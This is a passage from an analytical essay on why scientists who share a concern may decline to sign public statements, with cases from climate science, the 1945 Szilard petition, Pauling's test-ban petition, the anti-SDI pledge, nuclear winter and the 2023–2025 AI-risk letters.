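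Hansen also recalls a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that human-made warming was under way. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming was "probably there". It bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kuran uses a secret ballot as the test of a private preference, but the participants never held one. "Probably there" is also weaker than what Hansen had told Congress, so some of the difference between him and his colleagues was real disagreement.

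Hansen's main example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientists assess climate research for governments. It projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The authors left out any rapid change in how the ice sheets flow, because they had no reliable way to model it, but many readers took the range as a complete forecast. Hansen offered a different calculation. If the ice sheets added 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, the total by 2095 would be

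1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm

Half of the rise would come in the last decade. Hansen admitted he couldn't prove the doubling time, on which the whole result depends. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author of the IPCC report, gave a plainer reason for leaving the ice out, one of uncertainty rather than reticence: "we don't know enough to give an answer."

In 2021 the IPCC put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at 63 to 101 centimetres if emissions are very high, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. The worried glaciologists therefore had good reason to think the 2007 range was incomplete. Hansen's estimate of five metres remains far above what most of the field expects this century.

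### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues generalised Hansen's complaint in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argue that scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists fear overprediction more than underprediction, because overpredicting makes them look emotional in a profession that prizes detachment. A simple fear of being wrong wouldn't produce this bias, because a forecast can miss in either direction. The usual 95 per cent threshold in statistics also guards against false alarms more strictly than against missing a real effect.

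The evidence begins with old forecasts. In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated, and IPCC projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Temperatures, however, rose roughly as forecast.

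Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about the 2007 sea-level range. The IPCC authors had assumed that ice flow would stay much the same, though they could have used the existing ice-sheet models with warnings attached, presented several rough estimates, or described their range as a probable minimum. Several authors said the assumption was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues consider it the least alarming choice available, and suspect that groups writing a joint report are more prone to such choices than individuals. If so, a scientist's own estimate may be more alarming than the report they helped to write.

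Scientists can publish a forecast that turns out too low without privately expecting worse, but two of the interviews suggest that some did expect worse. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many future scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Shanklin attributed this to the need to preserve credibility, and Harris said that the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made others more careful. Both were describing what their colleagues thought, which is useful testimony but not a measurement of those views.

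Brysse and colleagues use the extinction of the dinosaurs to separate the norm of caution from outside pressure. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had caused the extinction, although no industry stood to lose money if they accepted it. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues favoured explanations that caused "minimum astonishment". But those geologists apparently believed what they were saying. A distaste for drama can shape what scientists think as well as what they publish, and if it keeps them from forming a more alarming opinion, an anonymous survey can't reveal one.

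### Forecasts that ran too high

Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that some forecasts were too pessimistic. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. But the late winter was unusually warm, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

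Brysse and colleagues use the ozone episode to show why scientists learn caution, but in that episode government scientists also issued a dramatic warning on incomplete evidence. Twenty years later Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice researcher at Cambridge, predicted that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016, and it didn't. The record low of 2012, which Brysse and colleagues list among the signs of underestimation, still stood in 2025. Comparing predictions with only a few years of observations can make the same body of research look too timid or too bold.

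A post on RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, rejects the reticence thesis. Its author points out that the idea lets people dismiss any expert who doubts an exciting doomsday theory by attributing the doubt to reticence. The author thinks the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, and a need to state more clearly what a forecast depends on.

A habit of leaving out what can't be calculated explains the 2007 sea-level range at least as well as a distaste for drama does. The effects left out happened to be mostly bad news. If a poorly understood cooling effect had been left out instead, the same habit would have made the forecast too alarming. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to examine many omissions, including those of reassuring effects, rather than a few chosen because they proved important.

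### What climate scientists expect and what they do

In 2024 the Guardian contacted every lead author and review editor of IPCC reports since 2018 it could reach, and 380 of the 843 (45 per cent) replied, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). Almost 80 per cent of respondents expected the world to warm by at least 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels this century. Almost half expected at least 3°C, and only 6 per cent thought governments would meet the 1.5°C target, according to the article's opening in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top Climate Scientists Expect Global Heating To Blast Past 1.5C Target*. If little more than a quarter of the non-respondents also expected at least 2.5°C, that would still be the majority view among all 843.

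The newspaper quoted many respondents by name. Their answers were close to an estimate the UN Environment Programme had published in November 2023, that countries' pledges would lead to warming of 2.5 to 2.9°C. The IPCC projects how much the world will warm under various levels of emissions, but does not forecast which level governments will choose. To answer the Guardian's question, respondents therefore had to make a political judgement that was outside their official work. Hundreds did so readily, which suggests that the norm does more to stop scientists from volunteering such opinions than from giving them when asked.

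A much larger survey by Fabian Dablander and colleagues, published the same year, covered scientists in all disciplines. The team sent about 250,000 emails, according to UC San Diego's *Climate Crisis Survey Reveals Scientists’ Willingness to Act*, and 9,220 people in 115 countries answered, a response rate of less than 4 per cent. The University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024) reports that 83 per cent of respondents were worried about climate change "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Far fewer had acted on it in public. The figures for willingness to act come from *How scientists can contribute to the social movements*, a 2025 paper that urges scientists to take part in them.

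| Action | Had done it (%) | Willing to do it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 29 | 58 |
| Legal protest | 23 | 47 |
| Civil disobedience | 10 | 45 |

The team warns that scientists already involved in climate issues may have been more willing to reply. The true shares in both columns are therefore probably lower, though the gap between them could be larger or smaller.

*Going Beyond Research* (2024), by Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, explains the gap in two steps. To become willing to act, a scientist first has to overcome obstacles such as fear of losing credibility or of repercussions. The university's account adds doubts that activism works and a lack of identification with activists. Willing scientists may still do nothing because they lack time or opportunity, or don't know any groups to join. Green Queen's *Four in 10 Scientists Don’t Eat Meat Out of Climate Change Concerns*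 also lists the belief that protest isn't a scientist's role. Of the respondents, 35 per cent thought legal protest did not damage scientists' credibility and 42 per cent were unsure, which leaves fewer than a quarter who thought it did.

*Actions speak louder than words* found that climate researchers reported about twice as many civic actions as other scientists. If the norm of professional caution were strongest where a scientist's own credibility is at stake, they should have reported the fewest. Climate researchers may be more worried because they know more, or the activists among them may have been especially likely to reply.

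Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, give a better idea of what the norm means to the people who hold it, using 2018 interviews with 47 experts in Britain and the United States, mostly climate scientists. Some interviewees thought advocates lose objectivity, or abuse their authority when they speak outside their field. One said scientists had a duty to inform the public, but that it was then up to individuals "to form decisions, then vote people into power". A scientist who believes this would decline to sign a demand for a carbon tax even if signing carried no risk.

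Other interviewees were afraid of their colleagues. One said a senior researcher had attacked them in public, and many younger interviewees wanted to do more advocacy but worried about their careers. Some planned to wait until they had established a reputation. Silence did not always come across as neutral, since one interviewee reported that people had taken theirs as support for the other side.

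### Does advocacy cost credibility?

Some scientists stay out of politics because they believe the public will otherwise stop trusting them. A survey across 68 countries led by Cologna (2025) only partly supports their caution. In it, 83 per cent of people agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science, while 49 per cent agreed and 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies.

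In the best-known experiment on the question, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each member of a nationally representative sample of US adults one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from a recent finding, through the pros and cons of different solutions and a general call for action, to endorsements of two specific policies. Only the post calling for more nuclear power stations hurt his credibility, PsyPost reported. An equally specific call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants did not, so participants seem to have objected more to the particular policy than to his endorsing one.

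Later experiments have had different results, partly because they compare different things. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article in which a professor discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found him more credible when he urged them to remove their tiles than when he only described the benefits, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. But few people object to greener gardens, and the advocating version also said that he had removed his own tiles, which may have persuaded some readers.

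*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) tested how endorsing or joining a protest affects trust in scientists. In the experiment, 2,856 Americans read about a march or an illegal blockade against offshore drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or joined it, and in others no scientist appeared. Fraser's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists. The data were about 38 times more probable if it had no effect than if it had one. The evidence on trust in Fraser himself was weak, and came only from comparing the versions in which he endorsed the protest with those in which he joined it. No version described him staying out of the protest, so the experiment couldn't show how getting involved at all affected trust in him.

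Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, made the missing comparison between activist and non-activist scientists and found that activism reduced credibility. In each of two experiments, Americans read about one scientist of each kind. In the first, with 491 people, the activist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist explained research to the media. In the second, with 636 people, police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway, while the other scientist taught and organised lectures.

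| Average rating | Activist | Non-activist |
|---|---|---|
| Rallies: competence (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.65 |
| Rallies: agreement with what the scientist wrote (1–7) | 5.35 | 5.43 |
| Arrest: credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Arrest: trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |

The difference in agreement could be due to chance, but the other differences were too consistent for that. The losses after the arrest were larger among people who already had little trust in science, the people activists most need to persuade. The activists still scored well above the middle of every scale. The descriptions may also have exaggerated the losses. The scientist who stayed out of trouble in the second experiment also answered everyone's questions openly and offered "evidence-based information", which would make anyone look more credible.

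Signing a public statement is much more like Kotcher's call for action, or attending a rally, than blocking a railway. It therefore probably does little harm to a scientist's standing with the public, and perhaps none if the request is uncontroversial. But all these experiments measured what the public thinks, and Messling and colleagues found that scientists worry mainly about their peers, who review and judge their work. An experiment could test that worry directly by asking climate scientists to rate the research of a colleague who had signed a letter.

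### How much of the silence is caution

At least 29 per cent of respondents to Dablander's survey were willing to advocate but hadn't. The norm of professional caution can't have stopped them, and a lack of time, skills or contacts is a likelier explanation. At most 42 per cent were unwilling, and some of those doubted that activism works or feared repercussions. Principled caution therefore probably held back a minority of respondents, though it may be more common among the scientists who ignored the email.

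The norm also does not stop scientists from signing in large numbers. In 2019 more than 11,000 signed a paper in the journal *BioScience* declaring a climate emergency. Caution seems to matter more for the content of a statement. A cautious scientist may accept that the climate is warming dangerously but refuse to endorse an uncertain sea-level figure or a demand for a particular policy. An organiser could gain that scientist's signature by removing the figure and the demand, even if the scientist is no more willing to take risks than before.

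## Agreement without endorsement, tested on nuclear weapons

Some scientists accept a statement's main claim, have no fear of the consequences and see nothing wrong with campaigning, yet still decline to sign. Suppose that in 1957 a physicist believes fallout from nuclear tests is harming people, and a colleague asks her to sign a petition for a test ban. She might refuse for any of these reasons:

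- The wording claims too much. The petition gives a number of deaths that she couldn't defend.
- The remedy is wrong. She wants governments to move the tests underground, not end them.
- The organisers are unwelcome company. She rejects their other causes and doesn't want newspapers to list her beside them.
- Private influence seems more useful. She advises the government, and expects officials to stop listening if she campaigns against them.
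- Signing seems futile. She thinks the president has already decided.
- Others will sign anyway. The petition has thousands of names, and hers would add almost nothing.

A scientist who declines to sign because she objects to the wording or the remedy would also vote against the text in a secret ballot, but she would vote for it if she declined for one of the other reasons. In all six cases, she would say yes if asked privately whether fallout is harmful.

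The scientists who built the first atomic bombs left good evidence of such reasoning in memoranda and letters that the US government later declassified.

### The Franck report and Szilard's petition

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had solved most of its problems in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, so its scientists had time to discuss how the United States should use the weapon. Seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a report on 11 June. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), they feared above all that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent. They recommended first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

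The Franck report allowed for bombing Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the report's case for a demonstration was tactical, not ethical. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Chicago laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, replied within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

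Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, then drafted a petition to President Truman on moral grounds. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, wrote their own versions.

| Text | Place | Main request | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck report, 11 June | Chicago | Demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first | 7 |
| Szilard's first draft, 3 July | Chicago | No atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | 59 |
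| Amended petition, 13 July | Oak Ridge | Warn Japan of a new weapon and share responsibility with allies | 18 |
| Szilard's final text, 17 July | Chicago | No atomic bombs unless Japan has refused published surrender terms | 70 |
| Separate petition, July | Oak Ridge | Describe and demonstrate the bomb before unrestricted use | at least 67 |
| Counterpetition, July | Oak Ridge | Use the bomb without such conditions | 2 |

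Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson are among the 70 signers listed with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). The other five were Franck, Donald Hughes, Glenn Seaborg, Joyce Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main writer. They had all signed the report, which opposed a surprise attack, so they can't have been hiding that opinion from the government. They may have thought the report had already made their case through official channels, objected to Szilard's moral argument, or been away when a copy came round. Someone counting signatures would have grouped them with the laboratory's supporters of immediate use.

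Szilard rewrote his petition to win more support. The first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan to German raids on England. He removed both passages. The first draft also asked Truman unconditionally not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, while the final version allowed him to consider using them after Japan had refused published terms.

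The number of signatures rose from 59 to 70. That fits the idea that strong wording had put some people off, but Szilard also had two more weeks to collect names. The change in wording may also have been too small to test the idea well. Kirstein calls the two versions "strikingly similar", because the body of the first draft had already mentioned publishing terms and giving Japan a chance to surrender.

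The 18 signers at Oak Ridge are better evidence that wording matters. They supported Szilard's first draft except for its final paragraph, which they replaced with their own. If they hadn't been able to change it, some or all of them might have declined to sign, and nobody would have known how much of the draft they agreed with.

Their two opponents, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, disliked the petition drive as well as the petition. They complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security. A colleague who agreed with Szilard about the bomb could have shared that worry, as the army did. The army stopped circulation at Oak Ridge because the petition implied that the project had a usable weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

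### Why Los Alamos sent no names

Szilard also sent his first draft to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that assembled the bombs. Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian physicist who worked there, wrote back in early July that he had decided to do nothing. *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (Teller, 1945) gives several reasons, and fear is not among them:

- He had no hope of clearing his conscience, and thought "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls".
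- He was not convinced by Szilard's objections. He believed that nobody could outlaw a single weapon and that the only hope was to end war itself. People had to learn how terrible the next war would be, and for this "actual combat use might even be the best thing".
- He thought that having built the bomb by "accident" gave scientists no special right to decide how to use it. That decision belonged to the people, so the one cause he felt entitled to pursue was lifting the secrecy.

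Teller added that he would stop working on the bomb if Szilard convinced him, but would hardly start protesting. So he might not have signed the petition even if he had agreed with Szilard.

Teller later gave a different account in an interview, saying that Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had talked him out of circulating the petition, and that he was ashamed to have given up "the right intention". The letter is the better evidence, since Teller wrote it before anyone had seen what the bomb did to a city. But *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy, with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, so he may have stressed the points his director would like. Still, Teller told Szilard bluntly that he disagreed, when he could have blamed pressure from above.

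Historians disagree about how firmly Oppenheimer acted. Kirstein writes that he blocked the petition at Los Alamos. Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, concludes in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller but issued no ban. Either way, we can't infer opinion at Los Alamos from the absence of names, because almost nobody there had the chance to sign. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the laboratory, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but believed the military had long since decided to use the bomb.

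Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. Yet he had just advised the government on the same question. Years later, in testimony quoted in a U.S. Army history, he said the advisers "didn't know beans about the military situation". He seems to have objected to public or organised pressure, since he was willing to influence the decision from inside.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, made a similar choice. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing knowledge of atomic energy with other countries, including the Soviet Union, and Churchill angrily refused. Albert Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr contact leading scientists abroad themselves. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that Bohr felt they should respect wartime secrecy. Bohr kept to the rules even after private persuasion had failed,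 so a sense of duty must have played a part as well.

Szilard had an answer for people like Hornig who thought the effort was useless. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the petition was unlikely to change events, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record". He recalled that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest could have cost them their lives. The petition had no effect, as the skeptics expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petitions until 1 August, an aide to the secretary of war filed them away, and Truman never saw them. But scientists who signed only to be on record achieved that, at least once the government declassified the petition in 1958.

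Fear may also have kept some scientists from signing in 1945. Szilard assured colleagues that they risked no more than the displeasure of some of their superiors, but he sealed the signed copy in an envelope for the president. Officials later listed the signers as "important" or "not important". Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers continued in weapons work, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they didn't want to.

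### A secret ballot with a vague question

While Szilard was collecting names, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who also helped run the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), eight section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups one at a time, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. About two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

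| Option (shortened) | Votes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15 |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11 |
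| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2 |

The phrase "military demonstration" in option 2 is ambiguous. It could mean exploding a bomb over empty land or an isolated military base, to show the Japanese its power while killing few people. It could also mean bombing a real target to frighten Japan into surrender. Kirstein notes that people at the time often used the phrase as a euphemism for attacking cities. Compton, whose letter supplied the options, had used it in June to describe what the Franck report wanted to avoid. On the second reading, destroying Hiroshima and then calling again for surrender comes close to option 2.

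Each side could therefore claim the result. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added options 1 and 2 and wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". In 1960 U.S. News & World Report added options 2 and 3 and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration before combat use. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) adds the first three options and finds 87 per cent in favour of some kind of military use, though most of those voters wanted Japan to have a chance to surrender first. Compton told Washington that his vote was "with the majority" and that the United States should use the bomb, but no more drastically than was needed to make Japan surrender.

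Because of this ambiguity, the ballot also can't show whether almost no one or a great many people agreed with Szilard's petition without signing it. If option 2 meant an attack, 58 of the 150 voters (39 per cent) wanted something milder as a first step. If it meant a harmless display, 127 (85 per cent) did. The turnout implies that about 225 people were eligible, so the figures for the whole laboratory would be roughly 87 and 190. If all of these people agreed with the petition, Szilard's 70 signers were about 80 per cent of its supporters under the first interpretation, but only 37 per cent under the second.

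The poll and the petition are even less comparable than these figures suggest. The signers included people from outside the groups that Daniels polled, the section chiefs chose whom to ask, and none of the five options mentioned publishing the surrender terms, which was Szilard's main condition. Secrecy let the scientists answer freely, but Daniels still couldn't tell how they had understood the question. He could have learned far more by asking whether the first bomb should be dropped on an inhabited area.

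### Pauling's petition and the people who collected names

The 1945 petitions were secret, so signers didn't have to think about how the press would describe the people who signed alongside them. In 1957 Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate, drafted a petition that was public from the start. It called for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and about 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, presented a worldwide version to the United Nations with more than 9,000 names.

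Pauling's appeal combined a call for a test ban with a scientific claim. It stated that radiation from every test damaged human health and would cause more children to be born with serious defects. Scientists still disagreed about the effects of very small doses. A physicist who doubted that such doses were harmful might want a test ban to slow the arms race, but be unable to sign a statement that justified it on health grounds. A geneticist could accept the health claim and still think that the United States needed the tests.

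Pauling's reputation also mattered. For years opponents had accused him of communist sympathies, and in June 1957 President Eisenhower said the scientists' campaign looked almost like "an organized affair". In 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling. The signers' names were already public, so it demanded the names of those who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, saying the subcommittee might use the information against people who had only worked for peace. It eventually dropped the matter without citing him for contempt.

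The subcommittee was more suspicious of the petition's origin than of its content. A scientist who expected this might have signed the same words for a professional society but not for Pauling. That scientist might have been afraid of the Senate or unwilling to join someone else's movement, and the two motives are hard to separate when the organiser is under attack.

Pauling's long list also illustrates the free-rider problem, in which people leave a shared task to others. When a petition has 9,000 signatures, one more increases the total by about 0.01 per cent. In Kuran's threshold model, each new name makes signing safer for the next person. But it also makes the next name less useful, so a scientist who was never afraid may be less inclined to sign as the list grows.

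### The pledge against missile defence

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build a shield against Soviet missiles. The signers declared the programme ill-conceived and dangerous, and promised not to seek or accept its money. By the spring of 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

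The same year, researchers at Cornell polled members of the National Academy of Sciences in the most relevant fields, without publishing individual answers. A large majority opposed the programme, and nearly all doubted that it could protect the American population from a Soviet attack. Private opinion therefore matched public opinion. If 80 per cent of physicists in the leading departments also opposed the programme, for example, then the 57 per cent who signed were about seven in ten of those who agreed. The true figure is unknown, because Academy members were older and more eminent than the average professor.

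Signing a pledge commits a person to act on an opinion, and the sacrifice varies from person to person. A cosmologist who would never have applied for missile-defence money gave up nothing by signing, while a laser physicist might have given up a laboratory's main source of funds. Others could oppose the programme but think a boycott pointless, since somebody else would take the money. Some of the physicists who didn't sign may therefore have fully shared the signers' view of missile defence but disagreed about refusing the funding.

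### Doubts about nuclear winter

In the cases so far, the scientists who kept quiet shared the concern that others expressed publicly. The debate over nuclear winter shows that silence can also hide doubts about an alarming claim. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze the interiors of continents after a nuclear war. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and left out the moderating effect of the oceans. Some physicists thought it was too crude to support the conclusion.

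Russell Seitz, a critic of the nuclear winter theory, quoted Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, in *The National Interest* in 1986 as calling the work "an absolutely atrocious piece of science". According to Seitz, Dyson despaired of setting the record straight because nobody wanted to be accused of favouring nuclear war. Dyson confirmed part of this in his 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*, where he wrote that as a scientist he wanted to rip the theory apart, but as a human being he wanted to believe it.

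Dyson held back partly because he feared for his reputation: he didn't want people to think he favoured nuclear war. He also seems to have hoped that the theory would make war less likely, so refuting it might do harm even if he was right. This second motive resembles Rambaut's worry in 2020 about the consequences of accusing China.

The evidence that many physicists did the same is weak. Seitz quoted other eminent doubters, but he was attacking the theory and chose the quotations. Several scientists also criticised the work openly. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that better models gave much milder cooling, and the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel published a harsh critique in *Nature* the same year. The private doubters may also have been wrong about the danger, since climate models from 2007 onwards have again produced severe cooling after a large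 nuclear war.

### How to tell the reasons apart

An organiser who has collected few names could change one condition at a time and see who signs. They could let people sign anonymously (with someone checking that they belong to the field), weaken the wording, or hand the statement to a different organiser. Each reason for declining would produce a different pattern of signatures, although the patterns overlap. A weaker text is usually also safer to sign, so extra signatures after a rewrite don't prove that people had objected to the wording. Anonymity is a better way to tell fear from disagreement, because it protects a frightened scientist but doesn't remove the objection of one who thinks a sentence is false.

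The table gives the likely response of someone who agrees with the main claim but declined to sign the original statement by name. It includes fear and professional caution for comparison.

| Reason for declining | Signing becomes anonymous | Wording is weakened | Organiser changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording claims too much | Still declines | Signs if the excessive claim goes | Still declines |
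| Remedy is wrong | Still declines | Signs only if the remedy goes or changes | Still declines |
| Organisers are unwelcome company | May sign, unless helping them at all is the objection | Still declines | Signs |
| Private influence seems more useful | May sign, since officials won't know | May sign if the text no longer criticises officials | Usually still declines |
| Signing seems futile | Still declines, as unnamed support carries less weight | Signs if the milder request has a real chance | Signs if the new organiser has influence |
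| Others will sign anyway | Still declines | Still declines, expecting even more signers | Usually still declines |
| Fear of consequences | Signs if they trust the promise | May sign if the text is less provocative | May sign if the organiser is less controversial |
| Professional caution | Still declines if the objection is to signing itself | Signs if the objection was to an uncertain figure or a policy demand | May sign for a scientific society |

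## Public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and July 2026, organisers published four widely reported statements about the dangers of advanced AI. They approached many of the same people each time with a different request, and some who turned down one statement signed the next. Those choices give some idea of why people declined, although the wording, the organiser and the state of the technology usually changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

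### The pause letter, March 2023

The first statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for a public, verifiable six-month pause, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Institute staff wrote it with advice from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By the end of March, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures, fewer than the 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec reported that spring, perhaps because it removed names it couldn't verify.

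Roose noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that few of the signatures came from the leading AI companies. The institute believed these companies would like a pause too, but felt they had to keep up with their competitors. It offered no evidence for this, and the executives gave other reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since said that a six-month moratorium wouldn't have helped, because only the signers might have stopped and nobody could have monitored the rest. He also thought chips would keep improving during a long pause, so far more people could build dangerous systems once it ended. Dario Amodei of Anthropic didn't sign either.

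Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, declined to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems because he thought the proposed pause was too little. A count of signatures doesn't distinguish him from someone who declined because they thought the letter was alarmist.

### One sentence on extinction, May 2023

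Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and solutions.

The sponsors also thought people were holding back. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe dangers, and that it is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts take those dangers seriously. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. He said even people in AI had the "very common misconception" that only a handful of their colleagues were "doomers".

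That is a claim of pluralistic ignorance. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers doesn't support it, because respondents' average prediction of how many colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible was almost exactly right. But most respondents were academics, while Hendrycks was talking partly about industry leaders, and the survey asked about an outcome less extreme than extinction.

More than 350 people had signed by the launch, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The organisers had shown the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, before it reached staff at the major laboratories, so employees who were nervous about signing first didn't have to.

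The three chief executives declined to sign the pause letter in March but signed the new statement in May. They probably did not become much more worried in between, so their refusal to sign in March was poor evidence that they thought the danger small. Hassabis would have liked the new statement to mention AI's benefits too, but he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. It is harder to tell whether the executives declined in March on principle or to protect their businesses. The May statement did not call for the pause they had criticised and would not cost their companies anything, so either motive would explain the change.

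The most prominent scientist not to sign was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. LeCun had said publicly that he thought fears of extinction were misplaced, so he was not someone who privately agreed but declined to sign.

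### A call for prohibition, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported that the signers included scientists, celebrities, politicians and religious leaders. The institute counted eight Nobel laureates among them. The number of signers has since passed 134,000, but hardly any of them build the most advanced AI.

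The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind, none in the companies' leadership. It lists nobody from Meta or xAI, although the institute's newsletter mentions Meta researchers among the signers. The only chief executive it lists is Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

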